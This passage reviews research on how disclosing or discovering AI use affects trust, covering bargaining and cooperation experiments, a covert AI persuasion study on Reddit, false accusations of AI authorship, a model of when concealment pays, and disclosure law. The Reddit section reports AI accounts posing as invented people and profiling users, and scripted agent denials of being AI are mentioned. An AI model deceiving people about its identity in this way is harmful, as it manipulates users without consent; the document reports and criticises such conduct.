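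A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three judgments: whether the practice is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the person is authentic. The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources saying that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six respondents (58%) had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. They tended to call the practice unusual when asked about common practice, lazy when asked about doing a job properly, and insincere when asked about sincerity. This is weak evidence for the three judgments because the questions already contained those ideas.

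The researchers then had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and reading a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and half saw only a spinning loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. People may also particularly want a human to handle a dismissal.

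Participants who saw the disclosure rated the director lower on all three judgments. Their answers fit a statistical model in which people first find the AI use unusual and then question the director's effort and sincerity. But the researchers measured these impressions without varying them separately, and they acknowledge that the order is uncertain. If the order is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, because fewer people will find it odd enough to think about.

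### What the label "AI" costs in bargaining

The penalty can also be financial. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the decisions of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three. Each group stayed together for ten rounds and had to divide 12 points in each. Any two players could settle a round by holding the same split for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Players couldn't talk and could only propose splits on a grid.

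The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label. The players therefore differed only in their labels, unlike in Dvorak and colleagues' games, where ChatGPT made some of the decisions. The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels.

| Outcome | Labelled "Human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
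| Rounds in which the player was part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| First offer from a "Human" player with one opponent of each kind | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| First offer from an "AI" player with one opponent of each kind | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Only 29% of the gap came from other players leaving them out of deals. The rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined, starting with the opening offers. Players labelled "AI" also offered less to others with that label, as would be expected of people who did not know how they appeared on other players' screens.

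Even when all three players agreed, those labelled "Human" still earned about 12 pence more per round. A unanimous deal could be unfair because a player who rejected a small share risked getting nothing if the other two settled without them. Anyone who judged these groups by how smoothly they reached agreement would have missed the unequal treatment.

Half of the groups heard that the AI players might be independent agents. The other half heard that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, which meant that a person would bear any loss. The gap was 16.0 pence for independent agents and 14.8 pence for delegates, so there was little evidence that describing the AI as someone's delegate narrowed it. But the estimate is imprecise, and delegation could have shrunk or widened the gap by about half. Godazgar and colleagues cite studies in which people seem to bargain more kindly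 with an AI when they understand that a human will receive its earnings.

The experiment can't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept a worse deal, or felt that it deserved less. About 9% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AIs, and their doubts may have made the measured gap slightly too small. The gap did not clearly change over ten rounds, but the players labelled "AI" had no special fairness or skill for their partners to discover.

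### A bot that did better in disguise

An earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, which gave them reason to learn how that partner behaved. Roughly half played with a person and half with a bot, and about half of each group received false information about which it was. The bot's algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged selfishness.

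When people thought the bot was human, it got more cooperation than real humans did, mainly because its partners kept cooperating while cooperation between humans declined. When people knew it was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which eliminated the advantage. People also cooperated less with humans whom the researchers had presented as bots.

The prejudice became clear only in the second round, when the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times higher with a supposed human, whatever the partner had done in the first. People had 50 rounds to see that the bot was a good partner, but they "just stuck to their prejudice," as Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*.

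The bot's own learning may also have reduced cooperation. It adjusted its target payoff according to what it received, and the target fell further when partners knew it was a bot. As the target fell, the bot became less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then disclosed the bot to 190 more participants and told them before the game that people are better off if they treat the bot as if it were human. The participants behaved essentially as if they had not read this advice. It was a single sentence, and a better explanation might work, but Schilke and Reimann similarly failed to soften an admission of AI use with careful wording.

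### Paying to punish AI users

In bargaining and in the prisoner's dilemma, treating a partner badly can be profitable. Niszczota and Grützner (2026) removed that motive in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*. They first paid people 20 pence per correct answer to count emojis in five pictures. Some workers could press a button to see an AI's answer. The researchers then recruited 491 UK adults, gave each 40 pence, and let them spend it on destroying the bonuses of workers who had got everything right. Every penny spent destroyed five, and nobody received the destroyed money.

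The table shows the average share of a worker's £1 bonus that participants destroyed. Participants could see how often each worker in one group had used the AI, but for the other group they had only each worker's own report.

| Tasks done with AI | Participants saw the real figure | Worker reported the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
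| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when a worker had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was spite or curiosity. The increase with AI use was large but uneven. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of the bonus of workers who had used AI for everything, while others destroyed all of it. Destroying 36 pence cost a participant only about 7 pence.

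Workers who said they had used no AI lost slightly more than those who participants could see had used none, apparently because participants suspected some of them of lying. Workers who reported using AI throughout, however, lost a little less than those who were seen using it throughout. Participants may have given them some credit for honesty, but far too little to offset what they lost for using AI.

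Each participant judged all 13 kinds of worker, which made AI use hard to ignore, but the results were similar when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at the first block of decisions. As a worker's AI use rose, participants who regularly used AI themselves increased their punishment less than others did. Knowing about AI or liking technology did not have this effect.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

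*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports that AI help with writing a message had little or no effect on trust, even when the recipient knew about it. In two online studies, 1,637 people played a trust game, and some could first write a message to win the other player's trust, with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant wrote faster, so they gained more trust per minute of writing, even when their AI use was disclosed.

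The evidence from negotiation is also mixed. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, Bahmani (2026) told some negotiators that their opponent had trained with AI or was getting help from it. The disclosure had no overall effect on outcomes. Any harm fell on the negotiators who were told, since women tended to do worse when they knew about the opponent's AI, while men's results stayed about the same.

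What people want from a message may explain some of these differences. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people gave their impressions of an imaginary author across six kinds of writing. After learning that AI was involved, they rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and the drop was largest for emotional and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some even appreciated its use. The elder brother's apology should show that he cares, whereas a message in a trust game mainly has to convince a stranger that the money will come back. But people can also be penalized for disclosing AI use in impersonal work, such as counting emojis.

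A label can also lower readers' opinion of the writer without lowering their trust in the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of the writing equally whether or not they thought its creator had used AI, but saw AI users as less qualified and less hard-working. It also describes research in which people rated AI-made adverts above human-made ones, and disclosure reduced that lead but did not eliminate it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. By contrast, investors in Schilke and Reimann's experiment trusted the firm less, perhaps because they were judging the company rather than the advert.

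Disclosing limited use of AI seems to bring a smaller penalty than disclosing that AI did the whole task, but there is still a penalty. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers found research abstracts clearest when the label said that a human had written them and an AI had edited them. They gave abstracts written entirely by AI the lowest scores for quality and trust. Sahebi and colleagues, however, found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages. These results are compatible if people prefer AI editing to full AI authorship but prefer no AI to either. Schilke and Reimann's proofreading test also suggests this order of preference.

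When an abstract had no disclosure, readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study also speculated about who had written it. A disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Writers may therefore gain less from not disclosing AI use when their readers are already wondering about it.

Disclosing AI use in detail may reduce readers' trust more than disclosing it briefly, even when both readers and writers want the detail. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and readers' trust fell only with the detailed version. Yet focus groups described in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* wanted more information about substantial AI use than a label gives. AI users often want to provide that information too. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) was willing to disclose AI use if there was a chance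 to explain how limited it had been.

People sometimes cooperate more with an AI partner that behaves well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls the drop in cooperation with artificial partners a "machine penalty" and stresses that it depends on conditions. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents overcame the penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. The altruistic agents' failure is consistent with the finding that very generous offers make people wary. Fairness may not always be enough either, since Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bot rewarded cooperation for 50 rounds and people still held back from cooperating.

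The penalty can also disappear when people can't tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players received only anonymous totals for their group, and labelling a member as AI made no detectable difference to cooperation.

### Will wide adoption end it?

Some evidence suggests that an AI label is a bigger disadvantage when few others carry it. Dibia describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they think only some of the content is AI-written. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the labels was 22 pence when two of the three players were labelled "Human" and 12 pence when two were labelled "AI".

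In groups where everyone had the AI label, average earnings were only about 5% lower than in all-human groups. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because the three players were dividing one pot, which had to go to someone. It is better to compare players whose opponents had the same labels. When both opponents were labelled "AI", players labelled "Human" still earned about 10 pence more per round than those labelled "AI". When both opponents were labelled "Human", the gap was about 15 pence. The two estimates overlap, so the penalty may not have shrunk.

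Wider use of AI has not clearly reduced the penalty for disclosing it. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing. An AI disclosure label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or 0.24 standard deviations, and the drop stayed about the same over the period of the research. Familiarity with AI did little to reduce the penalty among Schilke and Reimann's participants, but regular AI users were less severe in the emoji experiment.

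### How the penalty rewards concealment

People who don't disclose their AI use lose less trust than those who admit it if nobody finds out, but more if they are exposed. In Schilke and Reimann's research, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example by running an AI detector. They conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is, and a simplified version of the model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) can be used to work this out.

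Suppose a piece of work is worth v to a client who thinks that a person made it. If the designer discloses AI, the client values it at fv, where f is between 0 and 1. If the designer hides the AI and the client finds out, the client applies a further discount, k, and values it at kfv. With a probability p of exposure, hiding the AI is worth (1 − p)v + pkfv on average. Disclosure is the better choice only if

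p > (1 − f) / (1 − kf)

For illustration, suppose the 20% drop in trust for graphic designers is a 20% drop in value, so that f = 0.8. If exposure removes 20% of what is left (k = 0.8), disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 56%. If exposure removes half of what is left (k = 0.5), the threshold is 33%. Even if exposure makes the work worthless, the threshold is 20%. Disclosure becomes more attractive if exposure would also lose the designer future work, or if clients already discount work when nobody has said how it was made. A 10% discount of this kind lowers the 56% threshold to 38%.

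A student whose university checks every essay with a good detector might therefore be better off admitting to using AI. The elder brother has much less reason to admit it, because his brother is unlikely to suspect a chatbot and has no reason to run a family email through a detector. This calculation covers only the sender's self-interest, and the elder brother might still tell his brother because he thinks it is right.

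In the emoji experiment, a worker who used AI on every task and admitted it would lose about 32 pence of the £1 bonus, while one who falsely reported no AI use would lose about 12. False reports also cost honest workers who hadn't used AI, who lost about 2 pence more than they would have if participants could have seen who actually used it.

People's own accounts fit these incentives. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* worried that others would think they had done no work, and one said "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Shame should matter less as AI use becomes ordinary, but people also see no need to mention ordinary practices. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, which reports a survey of 777 researchers, identifies the normalisation of AI as a possible reason for not disclosing it.

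## What happens to trust when hidden AI use is discovered?

The designer's decision about whether to admit using AI depended on how much worse it is to be exposed than to admit it. Long, Oyewole and colleagues measured both in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an August 2025 conference paper. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

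Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited each post, some saw a label denying any AI use, and some saw no label. Another group also saw no label, but after the last post they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. In fact, all the posts came from the CDC's Instagram account, and as far as the researchers knew, AI had not made any of them. The groups differed only in what they were told about AI and when.

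Labeling the AI use at the start lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale but left trust in the CDC almost unchanged (−0.01). Revealing it late cut trust in the CDC by 0.51 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and made the CDC seem less transparent than the early label did. The early label didn't clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than no disclosure did. Labeling the posts "edited" by AI was no better than labeling them "generated".

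The early label also slightly reduced learning. Long and colleagues report that people who saw it knew 17% less of the content, but this figure appears to be the drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 6.3 of eight questions right on average, and at that level a 17% drop in the odds means about 0.25 fewer correct answers.

Long and colleagues conclude that people who heard nothing about AI did not suspect it. Their best evidence is that denying AI use made the posts only slightly more credible than saying nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had already suspected AI, a denial should have reassured them. But the researchers do not report asking participants directly whether they suspected AI, and humans had in fact made these posts, so participants who didn't suspect AI were correct.

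The late revelation also disclosed both that the CDC had used AI and that it had chosen to hide this, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 0.51-point drop. Discoveries of hidden AI use outside the experiment usually reveal both facts too.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-documented discovery of hidden AI use involved r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined these discussions with 34 AI-powered accounts.

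*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, reports that language models wrote 16 replies to each user's opinion. Another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

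The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. According to the draft, between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with 3% of human comments. These rates exclude more than half of the discussions because the original posts had since disappeared.

Many of the comments relied on invented people. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% included a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or personal experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

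According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The AI use became known because the team disclosed it to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, as its approved plan required. The moderators, rather than the researchers, told users on 26 April, roughly five months after the experiment began.

In an announcement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space". They had filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to oppose publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but replied that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

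That position did not last. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Its 2024 advice to the team, to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, had not been binding. Reddit removed the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

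### What the Reddit case shows about detection

The case supports the experiments in which people rarely thought of AI unprompted, and here users were arguing about things they cared about. Although there were no public complaints, some users may have had doubts and kept them to themselves. The moderators had to reassure users that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement, which suggests that the forum's rules discouraged accusations. Nobody asked users to judge the comments, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate.

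Users also had little evidence to judge from. The 1,532 AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread over 1,515 discussions, so most people saw only one in a discussion. Taken together, the comments were clearly more adversarial than human ones, appealed to authority more often, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. But the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original opinion, so one more argumentative comment would not have stood out.

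Reddit's software was better than its users at spotting the accounts. Its spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report. A shadowban hides an account's activity from other people without telling its owner. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, but Lee said the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a filter can flag a fake account without establishing who runs it or whether an AI writes its comments. The shadowbans presumably also hid some of the AI's comments, which gave users less opportunity to notice it.

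Researchers lost fewer accounts in another covert experiment on Reddit. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), they gave users awards from a bot and from accounts that appeared to be human. Six months after the experiment began, Reddit had shadowbanned two of the "human" accounts and left the others alone. Handing out awards is less conspicuous than posting dozens of long arguments, which may explain the difference.

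The Zurich case is weaker evidence about trust, because nobody measured trust before and after the announcement. Users also learned all at once that AI had written the comments, that the personal stories were false, that a program had profiled them, and that they had been research subjects without consenting. They might have been much less angry if an AI had only offered good arguments under a human name.

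Some of the reaction concerned trust in other users. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab, asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can work if they don't. One reader commented that the trust had been misplaced to begin with. Another replied that no one would be able to persuade them online if such AI became common.

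### What suspicion does without any discovery

People can lose trust in someone merely because they suspect them of using AI. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), using "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that some messaging programs offer. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes, and randomly decided who could use Google's smart replies. Participants couldn't see which of their partner's messages were smart replies.

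Friendlier people might use more smart replies, so simply comparing heavy and light users could mislead. Hohenstein and colleagues therefore relied on the random assignment of who had smart replies available. Since the partner couldn't see whether they were available, any effect of availability on the partner's ratings should have come from their use. On this analysis, people who used more smart replies seemed more cooperative, and their partners felt closer to them and wrote more positively themselves.

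In a second experiment with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's smart replies were more positive than conversations with deliberately negative suggestions, but not clearly more positive than conversations with no suggestions. Smart replies may therefore help people get along without making the conversation noticeably warmer.

After the conversations in the first experiment, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often their partner had used them. The more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and likable they found the partner, regardless of actual use. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Actual use therefore explained only about 5% of the variation in suspicion, and many of the people suspected must have used few or no smart replies.

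This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the low ratings. Someone who found their partner cold may have decided afterwards that a machine wrote the replies, much as disappointed readers blamed AI for bad books. But other experiments show that telling people a writer used AI lowers their opinion of the writer. Most likely, people suspect someone they dislike of using AI, and then like them even less.

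The mere possibility of AI use may also make people doubt messages that humans wrote. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health support, participants worried that people asking for help would wonder whether anyone had really read their posts. The study calls this an "authorship spillover effect", but it reports what participants expected, so it can't show how often the effect occurs. *LLM or Human?* describes research in which readers did become suspicious of abstracts that humans had written without AI, when nothing disclosed how they were written.

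### The wrongly accused

A false suspicion may lead only to a slightly cooler reply, but a formal accusation can keep someone from getting a job. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who needed six months to clear her name. Her academic record was marked "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate position. Another student produced dozens of pages of evidence to answer a software report that had flagged 84% of an essay. The university also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, which it says it no longer does.

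Internal documents show that the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated" but says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. If both the total and that share are right, it dismissed about 1,500 cases. Some students whose cases it dismissed may have used AI, and some it found guilty may have been innocent, so the number of false accusations is unknown. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

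Students under investigation often suffer before the case is decided, and innocent students go through the same process as guilty ones. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 students whom their universities had investigated. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, and only three had normal levels of depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny, the students were recalling past feelings, some were guilty, and some were accused of misconduct other than using AI.

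False accusations may affect some groups more than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. These figures are self-reported, and some teenagers may have denied real AI use, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large difference between groups.

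Chambers and Kelley also tested claims that autistic people's writing attracts false accusations. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap widened slightly when they cut every post to the same length. But the detector dates from 2019 and was designed for GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the software universities use now, or about human readers.

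Writers can't avoid suspicion by avoiding one style, because readers differ in what they take as a sign of AI. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared 74 surveys of students in Vermont with 11,882 warnings that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI text. The students suspected neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors suspected enthusiastic, promotional writing. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting. Promotional writing is out of place in an encyclopedia, for example, as is neutral writing in a message to a friend.

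Calling something "ChatGPT" can also be an insult rather than a claim about who wrote it. The survey included a short conversation in which one person remarks "this feels very chatgpt", and some students took this as dismissing what the other person had said, a criticism that denying AI use would not answer.

Accusations of AI use have become easier to make on Wikipedia. Editors now give shorter reasons, and in a growing share of cases they only point to a community noticeboard, without naming anything in the text. But three editors placed about 70% of the warnings, so the trend may reflect a few people's habits. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the editors were right.

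Accusations of AI authorship do not always visibly hurt a book's sales or ratings. In Dibia's sample of Amazon bestsellers, books that reviewers had accused of AI authorship had a median sales rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the rest (lower is better). The most-accused book still averaged 4.1 stars out of five. But a book whose sales collapsed after an accusation would not have been on a bestseller list, so the sample could have missed the worst cases.

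### When does concealment pay?

A simpler version of the designer's calculation uses trust instead of the value of the work. Let D be the trust a sender loses by disclosing AI use and E the trust lost if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is p, concealment costs pE on average, so a purely self-interested sender does better by concealing when

pE < D, or p < D / E

Suppose, with invented values, that disclosure causes a loss of D = 1 and exposure causes a total loss of E = 1.5. Concealment then has a smaller expected loss than disclosure as long as the chance of exposure is below 1 / 1.5 ≈ 67%. If exposure instead added 1.5 to the loss from disclosure, E would be 2.5 and the threshold would be 40%.

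Long and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with measured values.

| What the sender counts | D | E | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Trust in the CDC | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Trust in the CDC and credibility of the posts | 0.19 | 0.51 | 37% |

An agency that cares only about its reputation should disclose AI use unless exposure is very unlikely. The 2% threshold is imprecise, because the true loss from early disclosure could plausibly be as high as 0.17, which would raise the threshold to 33%. The last row arbitrarily treats a point of message credibility as worth a point of trust, and it assumes that exposure comes too late to affect how people read the posts, as it did in the experiment. An agency therefore has more reason to conceal AI use if it mainly wants people to believe a message now than if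 it wants their long-term trust.

In private correspondence, the chance of exposure is probably well below most of these thresholds, but senders have to guess it and may guess too low.

The calculation treats exposure as a single risk, but people who deal with each other repeatedly run it again and again. Suppose each message carries a 2% chance of exposure, independently of the others. Over n messages, the chance of at least one exposure is

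1 − 0.98ⁿ

This passes 67% at the 55th message. If the sender could admit the habit and incur D only once, hiding it through a long correspondence would be a bad choice, even though hiding it in any one message looked safe. Exposure could also do more damage later, because the other person might start to doubt all the earlier messages.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the sender. If the younger brother learns about the chatbot, he may wonder whether his brother meant the apology, and wish he had known before agreeing to split the proceeds. Even if he never finds out, he loses something, because he might have decided differently had he known. A company that hides AI in its customer service may make customers suspicious of competitors that employ people. Because these harms fall on others, concealment can benefit each sender while leaving everyone worse off. False suspicion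 makes this worse, since people who write everything themselves benefit less from it if others doubt them anyway.

### Does trust recover?

No study appears to have followed people for weeks or months after they discovered hidden AI use. Long and colleagues measured trust immediately after the revelation and called for longer studies. Their participants learned about one agency's posts in a survey and may have forgotten what they learned by the next day.

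Related experiments differ on how long the effects of AI involvement last, and none tested what happens after someone discovers a deception. In the Reddit award experiment, awards from a bot reduced users' engagement "at least temporarily", but how long the effect lasted is unclear. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people stayed reluctant to cooperate with a well-behaved bot throughout. In Argyle and colleagues' gun-law chats, the benefits of politer messages disappeared within three months.

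Whether trust recovers probably depends on what the person who hid the AI does next and whether the two people still need each other. The brothers might talk it over and find that the apology was sincere, but members of a large anonymous forum can't question every stranger who might be an AI.

Researchers could learn more from the r/ChangeMyView case without deceiving anyone again. They could compare how many people posted, and how often they awarded deltas, in the months before and after 26 April 2025, using similar forums to account for general changes on Reddit. A lasting fall in deltas would suggest that users had become harder to persuade, but it would not show whether they thought they were talking to machines.

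## What disclosure is required, and what should be?

Users of r/ChangeMyView learned about the AI accounts because the researchers' approved plan required them to tell the moderators. Few people who hide their use of AI have to follow such a plan. Whether the other side finds out usually depends on the law and, where no law covers disclosure, on whether the person using AI thinks it is right to tell them.

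The broadest law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems must design them so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data such as facial features. They must also label deepfakes and some AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

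The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave suppliers four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out ways to comply with the marking and labelling duties, but it does not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least part of the code by mid-November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

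The article is short, so much depends on how regulators read it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading so far. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### An apology, a bargaining agent and a price

Under these rules, the elder brother doesn't have to tell anyone about the chatbot. The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The elder brother has to be told that the chatbot is an AI, but the younger brother doesn't, because a person passes on the text and he never interacts with the chatbot himself. The labelling duty doesn't apply either, since a private email is not a publication.

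The chatbot's supplier does have a duty to mark the text invisibly and give people a way to detect the mark, because the chatbot wrote most of the email. If the elder brother had written the email himself and used AI only to correct his grammar or polish a few phrases, it would need no mark. According to the European Commission, this exception doesn't cover editing that materially changes a text's meaning, style or intent. Translations need no mark, and neither does speech from tools that help people with disabilities communicate.

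A mark helps the younger brother only if he looks for it. The Act says that people must get the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For marked text, the Commission takes this to be the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check where the text came from. The rule therefore depends on people being suspicious, which they rarely are. The mark may also be lost before the text reaches him. If the supplier stores it in a file's metadata, pasting the words into an email removes it. A watermark in the choice of words can survive pasting, but editing weakens it, and it is hard to detect in a short text.

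Businesses can also send AI-drafted messages without saying so. A customer service worker who properly reviews an AI's apology and sends it counts as the person the customer is dealing with. If the software sends the apology itself, it has to identify itself, even if a human could have stepped in.

The rules for bargaining agents are much stricter. An AI agent that negotiates with people has to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it represents. A supplier who can't predict whether an agent will interact with a person should design it to identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely. An agent also has to say that it is an AI when someone asks. The denials that Yan and colleagues scripted for their group-chat agents would break this rule in an ordinary product. However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for research, which could allow the hidden-mediator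 experiment that no one appears to have run.

Suppliers do not have to disclose an AI that is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, as has repeatedly happened in the experiments.

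The freelance designer's case shows a gap in Article 50. If her program writes to the client, it has to identify itself. If she types the messages herself, no disclosure is required because the client interacts only with her, even though the program still chooses every figure.

Prices seem to fall outside Article 50 altogether. The Commission's guidelines do not specifically discuss prices, but they exclude recommender systems and background decision tools from the duty to announce an AI, because people do not interact with these directly. They also exclude short sequences of numbers from the marking duty. But another EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive, requires a business selling online to tell customers when it has used automated decision-making to personalise the price.

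### California and New York

California has had a bot law since 2018, but it is much narrower than Article 50. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity only if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the communication to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous statement that the bot is a bot removes liability. The law therefore seems to allow an agent to bargain under a human name as long as it is honest about the goods.

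The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the bot law, but a committee held it back in August 2025. In September 2026 the governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), a separate law on customer service chatbots.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, covers only prices. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must display a notice saying so. Using AI without personal data doesn't trigger this requirement. If Instacart's price tests used no personal data, as the company said, the Act would not have required a notice.

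The table shows whether each law requires someone to tell the other side that AI is involved. Its entries are for a case where neither bargaining program uses personal data about the person on the other side.

| Case | EU | California's bot law | New York's pricing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends an apology that AI wrote or edited | No, though AI-written text needs a hidden mark | No | No |
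| An AI agent bargains directly with a person | Yes | Only if it also deceives them about the content to encourage a sale | No |
| A program makes the decisions and a person types them | No | Probably not | No |
| AI sets a price using the customer's personal data | Yes, for personalised prices online | No | Yes |
| AI sets a price without personal data | No | No | No |

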